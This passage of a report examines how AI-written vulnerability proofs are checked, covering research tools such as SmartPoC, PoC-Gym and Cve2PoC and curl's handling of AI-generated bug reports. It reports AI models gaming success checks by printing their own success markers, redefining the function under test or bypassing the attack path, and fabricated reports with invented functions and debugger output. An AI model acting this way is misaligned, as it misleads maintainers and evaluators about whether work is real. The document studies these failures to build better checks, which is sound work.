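| Audits | 428 | 395 | 370 | 365 (98.65%) |
| Benchmark, repaired | 139 | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Audits, repaired | 100 | 57 | 1 | 0 |

The state comparison rejected most of the tests that ran without demonstrating the flaw. In the first two rows, there were 43 such tests. The comparison removed 36 of them but also removed seven valid ones. On the repaired contracts, 121 tests still ran, and SmartPoC accepted only two.

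The precision figures of 98.32% and 98.65% come from reports that the datasets listed as true, so they mainly measure whether the tests were genuine. The repaired contracts are better evidence that SmartPoC can reject false reports. On those contracts, the state comparison acted as a filter for false reports, although Zhao and colleagues list SmartPoC as having none.

SmartPoC does worse on raw warnings. Chen and colleagues ran six analysis tools on the two original sets and on 114 recently published Ethereum contracts, and the experts checked random samples of the warnings that SmartPoC confirmed. In the original sets, 76.5% and 80.0% of the sampled confirmations were correct. For the recent contracts, SmartPoC confirmed 236 of 545 warnings, and 64 of the 85 that the experts checked (75.3%) were real flaws.

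Judging from the samples, SmartPoC wrongly confirmed about one in six of the false warnings about the recent contracts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the false reports about repaired contracts. The wording of the warnings probably explains part of the difference. One of the tools writes very short warnings, and 14 of SmartPoC's 20 false confirmations for that tool came from the model misreading them. If a warning doesn't make clear what result is forbidden, the model has to infer it and may confirm intended behavior as a flaw.

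SmartPoC also failed to confirm about 15% of the listed flaws. At least 14 of the benchmark and audit entries were mistakes in the data. In one, a contract pays out only if two clock readings are more than 24 hours apart, but both readings come from the same moment, so it can never pay.

### Tests that pass without showing the flaw

In *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), three AI models wrote tests for 20 published flaws in Java programs. To pass, a test had to finish normally and print the marker `[VULN]`, which the instructions allowed only after the test had checked that the attack worked. In some runs, the test also had to reach a line that an analysis tool had identified as dangerous. The researchers re-ran the passing tests and recorded which code each one executed.

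| Setting | Runs | Passed | Passed without reaching the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 60 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| Marker and dangerous line | 278 | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Total | 338 | 116 | 51 (44%) |

The true number of false accepts may be higher, because a test can reach the faulty code without triggering the flaw. For example, Bob runs `read_note` whenever he reads one of his own notes. The models also received more information in the second setting, so the extra check may not explain all of the improvement.

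Some tests passed because they printed their own success message. One test, for the Java framework Apache Dubbo, printed the marker if a certain file existed, then printed a second success message whether or not it did. Antiproof and Ulysses avoid this by ignoring the test's own success messages and checking for the secret or its effect. SmartPoC is less protected because it reads the state values from log lines that a model added to the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can write incomplete or misleading checks.

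In other cases, the test replaced the function it was supposed to test. For a flaw in plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks archives, the model wrote its own faulty unpacking function and attacked that. A test for the notes service could do the same by defining a new `read_note` with no owner check, and would still pass after the developers fixed the real one. SmartPoC removes duplicate functions to prevent this, though Chen and colleagues warn that subtler changes could get through. Antiproof runs the test and the target in separate containers connected by a network, so a function defined in the test doesn't affect the target.

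A test can also use the real code but skip the path an attacker would have to take. For plexus-utils, a library of helper functions, the expected evidence of an attack was a new file, but the test created that file by calling the library in an ordinary, permitted way. Antiproof tries to prevent such shortcuts by allowing only the access a realistic attacker would have, and by having people check that the installation enforces this limit.

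This is harder for SmartPoC because a Foundry test can act as any account. A test may legitimately need to act as the contract's owner, for example to set a fee before the attack. But if it also acts as the owner during the attack, it may show only that the owner can do something owners are allowed to do. Chen and colleagues say their safeguards reduce the risk that a test bypasses the intended path but cannot rule it out.

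Gezgin and colleagues did not apply a differential check, although their benchmark includes the repaired programs. Such a check would have exposed many of the false accepts.

### When a model gives the verdict

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, describe Cve2PoC, which writes tests from public descriptions of flaws. When a test fails, one loop corrects the code and the other changes the plan of attack. An oracle with three layers decides whether a test has succeeded:

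1. It rejects tests that time out or stop with a serious error.
2. It looks for a success marker in the output, or for other signs such as a message that a file has been created.
3. If the result is still unclear, a language model reads the output and decides.

The model that writes the test also puts the success marker in it. A test that prints the marker without demonstrating the flaw can therefore pass at the second layer without reaching the judge, which Liu and colleagues use to save effort on unclear cases.

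Cve2PoC succeeded on 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 flaws in three languages. The same oracle determined success, so these figures include any false accepts. Without the judge, the first figure fell to 75.2%, a loss of about 30 flaws. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to keyword matching that misclassified the output. The judge may also have wrongly accepted some of those 30, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Three security professionals rated a sample of the tests, but for readability, reusability and professionalism, so their ratings do not resolve this either.

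The paper's definition of success requires a test to fail on a repaired version, and its introduction promises differential testing, but none of the three layers runs a repaired version.

*FORGE* (2026) relies even more on a model judge, but gives it better evidence. For each action by the attacking agent, the judge receives the request and the reply, the application's source code, and a record of the server's files, processes and logs. It does not use the agent's account, so the agent cannot get a better verdict by describing a failed attack as a success. The judge can still misread the evidence or reach a different verdict on a second reading, as Xiaomi found with its own model judge, but it can assess flaws for which nobody has written a verifier.

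## curl: bug reports from strangers

Unlike FORGE's judge, a maintainer who opens a bug report from a stranger often has only the stranger's account of what happened. The team behind curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, has to judge many such reports. Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. His post *The pressure* says the team was getting more than one vulnerability report a day by May 2026. The team publishes reports once it has dealt with them, so anyone can see how the false ones fail.

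### A crash that never happened

On 4 May 2025, curl received a report of a high-severity flaw through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for software projects. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), by the user evilginx, describes a malicious server that makes two streams of data depend on each other. Connecting to it supposedly crashes curl 8.13.0 in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. evilginx supplied server code, a launch script and a debugger session that ends in a segmentation fault. One processor register held 0x4141414141414141, which is the letter A eight times and a common sign that an attacker's data has overwritten memory.

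Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk he gave in October, took apart a report with the same features. The function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents are inventions. Most of this comes out as soon as someone tries the instructions:

| Claim | Result of trying it |
|---|---|
| The script crashes curl 8.13.0 | curl does not crash |
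| A breakpoint on the named function stops the program there | The debugger finds no such function |
| A register holds eight As, and the function keeps calling itself | There is no crash to inspect |
| An attacker could run code on the victim's machine | Replay can't rule this out, but no evidence for it is left |

The maintainer needs a build of curl with HTTP/3 support, because many copies lack it and would stop with an error before contacting the server. Searching the source code for the function's name is even quicker. Another clue is in evilginx's patch for the server software, which identifies two versions of a file as 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a. Real identifiers of this kind look random, but these run through the digits and letters in order.

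A report from November 2025, *Vulnerability Report*, gives a maintainer even less to replay. It describes an overflow in code that curl uses only on IBM's OS/400 system, but its instructions are for Linux, where a normal build would presumably leave that code out. They also rely on a script missing from the report. The sanitizer output is labelled "Example Proof" and has rows of Xs and Ys instead of memory addresses.

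### A real crash in the wrong program

Some false reports come with a program that does fail. In *("possible") UAF* (2025), the user 7mkrooal reported that curl frees a block of memory in the function `cf_h2_proxy_ctx_free` and then uses it again. The attached program allocates a block, frees it and reads it, so ASan would report a use after free on every run. But the program never calls curl. It defines its own function with the same name as curl's, and the error is in the program's own code.

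A checker that accepted any sanitizer report would confirm this flaw, and so would one that only looked for the name of a curl function. The rest of the call stack shows the problem. Here is the part that records who freed the block, next to what a crash in the real library would look like:

| In 7mkrooal's program | In the real library |
|---|---|
| `free` | `free` |
| `cf_h2_proxy_ctx_free` | `cf_h2_proxy_ctx_free` |
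| | other internal curl functions |
| | a public function, such as `curl_easy_perform` |
| `main` | `main` |

An application can reach curl's internal functions only through a public one, but no public function appears between `main` and the supposed fault. A maintainer can confirm the suspicion that the fault isn't in curl by compiling the program on a machine without curl, where it will fail in the same way. 7mkrooal admitted to being a beginner and using AI, so the report was probably an honest mistake.

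A genuine call stack can also fail to prove that a bug exists. In *Buffer overflow in strcpy*, rootgh0st (2024) submitted one that contains functions from the encryption library OpenSSL and the operating system but none from curl, and insisted that the fault was in curl anyway. But the debugger had paused the program at a breakpoint in `strcpy`, a standard function that programs call all the time, and the program had not crashed.

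rootgh0st also attached a program that was meant to show an attacker taking control. It writes 72 bytes into its own 128-byte buffer, which overflows nothing, and then starts a command shell with an ordinary system call. Anyone who ran it would see a shell appear, as promised, without curl being involved.

These programs are fairly easy to dismiss because they never use the library. It is harder when a program does call the library but passes it something wrong, as in this use of the toy function:

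```c
int main(void) {
    uint8_t rec[4] = {8, 1, 2, 3};
    return copy_record(rec, 9);     /* rec holds 4 bytes, not 9 */
}
```

The call breaks the function's contract by passing the wrong length, so `copy_record` tries to copy eight bytes from an array that has only three left. ASan reports a stack-buffer-overflow with `copy_record` directly above `main`, just as it might for a flaw in the library. Further down, ASan locates the bad address just past `rec`, which belongs to `main`. This helps distinguish the bad call from the toy's real flaw, where the program overruns a block that `copy_record` allocated.

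Even this isn't conclusive, because a library that ignored a correct length could also overrun the caller's array. The maintainer has to compare the length in the call with the array's actual size. curl's disclosure policy generally excludes flaws that appear only when an application uses the library in a way the documentation doesn't allow.

### The end of the bounty and the return of the reports

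curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne in April 2019. The bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. In its earlier years, over 15% of submissions turned out to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, a list that Stenberg keeps under the username bagder, had 36 entries by November 2025.

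Stenberg said the HTTP/3 report "pushed me over the limit", according to *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* (2025). He began asking all reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent in slop. At that time, he had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

On 26 January 2026, Stenberg published *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and from 1 February curl paid nothing for reports. He suspected money was a large part of the problem. But HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply, so money can't be the whole explanation.

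Reports fell substantially after the bounty ended. curl had moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, which may also have discouraged people. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, partly because GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports, but did not resume payments.

The reports began to come back that month, and they were much better. By late May they were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg says fabricated reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Many included a good reproducer, his word for a script or program that triggers the problem. Producing one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two".

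The curl team was so overloaded that it accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders can help judge and fix them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Public reports give attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The change covers most of the team's work, because over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below high severity.

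### Real bugs that may not matter

In early November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source projects for flaws. Each came with a reproducer. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

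| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, before 2025 | over 15% | – | – |
| Bounty, 2025 | under 5% | – | – |
| All reports, earlier in 2026 | over 11% | about 43% | – |
| Scan with Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |

The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so earlier in the year it might have accepted a few more of the 45 reports. Still, 41 of them described a real problem. Replaying the reproducers could show the team that curl behaved as described, but not whether that behaviour put anyone at risk, which is the last of the four claims people make when they say a PoV works.

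Answering that question takes up most of the team's time. Stenberg said in his talk that assessing a report takes hours to days, that better reports take longer, and that the fix is usually quick. Deciding how serious a flaw is can be at least as hard as confirming it, and Stenberg finds that reporters normally rate their findings several levels more severe than the team does.

One report from December 2025 took more than six months to settle, though nobody disputed the bug. When curl checks a website's certificate, it compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address. The code wrongly accepted a name that begins with a dot, as in `https://.example.com/`, if the certificate covered every name ending in `.example.com`. The team fixed this on 8 December and added tests.

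But such a name is illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would generally need access to the victim's own machine or network to make it resolve to an address. The team decided that the risk was too small for a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees these numbers. MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with it on 24 June 2026. Stenberg defends this strictness by pointing out that every CVE for curl creates work for security teams all over the world.

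curl's policy also excludes many failures that would have scored in DARPA's 2025 competition. If a malicious server can make curl crash and do nothing worse, the team will probably not call it a vulnerability. Such a server can already cause trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, and applications should be able to cope with an ordinary crash. Small memory leaks and transfers that never end are usually not vulnerabilities either.

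The policy also excludes flaws that nobody could trigger in practice on existing hardware. *Integer Overflow in curl_multi_get_handles() Leading to Heap Buffer Overflow* (Sun, 2026) describes a counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion simultaneous transfers. curl would then allocate too little memory and write past the end of it. Sun estimates that reaching that point would take about 32 terabytes of memory, so although the code's arithmetic may well be wrong, very few machines could demonstrate the overflow.

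Serious flaws need the same judgement. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that curl could use freed memory after an upload to a malicious server, and included a Docker image that reproduced the problem. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. An attacker could in principle run code on the victim's machine, but only if the upload was about the right size and curl's memory had a particular layout. Most attempts would probably just crash curl. The team therefore rated the flaw high instead of critical.

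### Limits at Google and Apple

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products, such as the programming language Go. Google explained that automated submissions had risen and "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Some flaws that affect Google Cloud may still qualify under a separate programme, and Google has promised an update in early 2027.

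This seems to conflict with curl's experience, since fabricated reports to curl had almost disappeared by then. Google was still paying for reports, which may have attracted more bad ones. Part of the difference could also come from how reports are counted. A bounty programme may call a report invalid if it describes a real bug that doesn't affect security, and curl gets many of those.

Apple has limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), anyone who reaches the limit must wait 30 days before filing again, but can ask for a higher limit. The limit initially blocked Bynario, a seven-person security team that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks. One of its exploits could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

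These measures reduce the number of reports without testing whether they are true. Google's freeze turns away even a reporter with a perfect PoV, and Apple's limit held up a working exploit. A proof requirement could have distinguished Bynario's exploit from a fabricated one, but it would have had to check the outcome, as Antiproof's does, because the exploit did not corrupt memory.

### Whether to demand a PoV

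Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, ideally one that the team can build and run by itself, but curl's policy doesn't require one. His main argument is that the developers need a test case for the fix anyway, so a reporter who leaves out the reproducer passes the work of writing it on to them. There are also far more people looking for flaws than maintainers to check them.

AI has made this imbalance worse. In his talk, Stenberg cited an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review each finding for 30 minutes would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. If reporters had to supply an input and a machine replayed it, many wrong findings would never reach a person.

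The rule would have helped curl most in 2025. An automatic replay would have stopped evilginx's report, and the OS/400 report had nothing to replay. The rule would help less now that reporters can easily generate reproducers, and it would have removed none of OSS Scanner's 45 findings if their reproducers worked. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to assessing which are real. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go security team, doubts that outsiders can help with that assessment unless the maintainers already trust them. A PoV partly solves this because maintainers can replay it without trusting the sender, but they still have to judge the impact themselves.

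A strict rule would also turn away honest people. Someone who notices a missing check while reading the code may not have the time to build a PoV, or access to a good AI model. Others may find a flaw that depends on rare timing or unusual hardware. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems, and Stenberg values AI tools partly because they can examine code for systems where the team can't run its other analysers. A flaw in the OS/400 code would be hard to replay without an IBM machine.

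The choice of oracle matters even more. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg attributes only 14 of them (17%) to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Requiring an ASan report would probably have excluded most of the other 67. A less drastic policy would be to handle reports with a working PoV first and read the others when there is time.

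Maintainers who ask for PoVs also have to run them safely. For a library like curl, a PoV is often a program, because something has to call the library or act as the malicious server. evilginx told the maintainers to download a networking library, modify it, install it and run a script. curl's maintainers can change code that ends up on billions of devices, so a hostile reporter could gain far more by breaking into one of their computers than by winning a bounty.

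The safest place to run such a program is a temporary virtual machine with no passwords or signing keys on it. The program rarely needs internet access once the maintainer has installed everything, because curl can connect to the server inside the same container. A Docker image like Tong's saves time, but it contains the reporter's copy of curl, so a maintainer should copy a stranger's script out of the image and run it on a clean build of curl.
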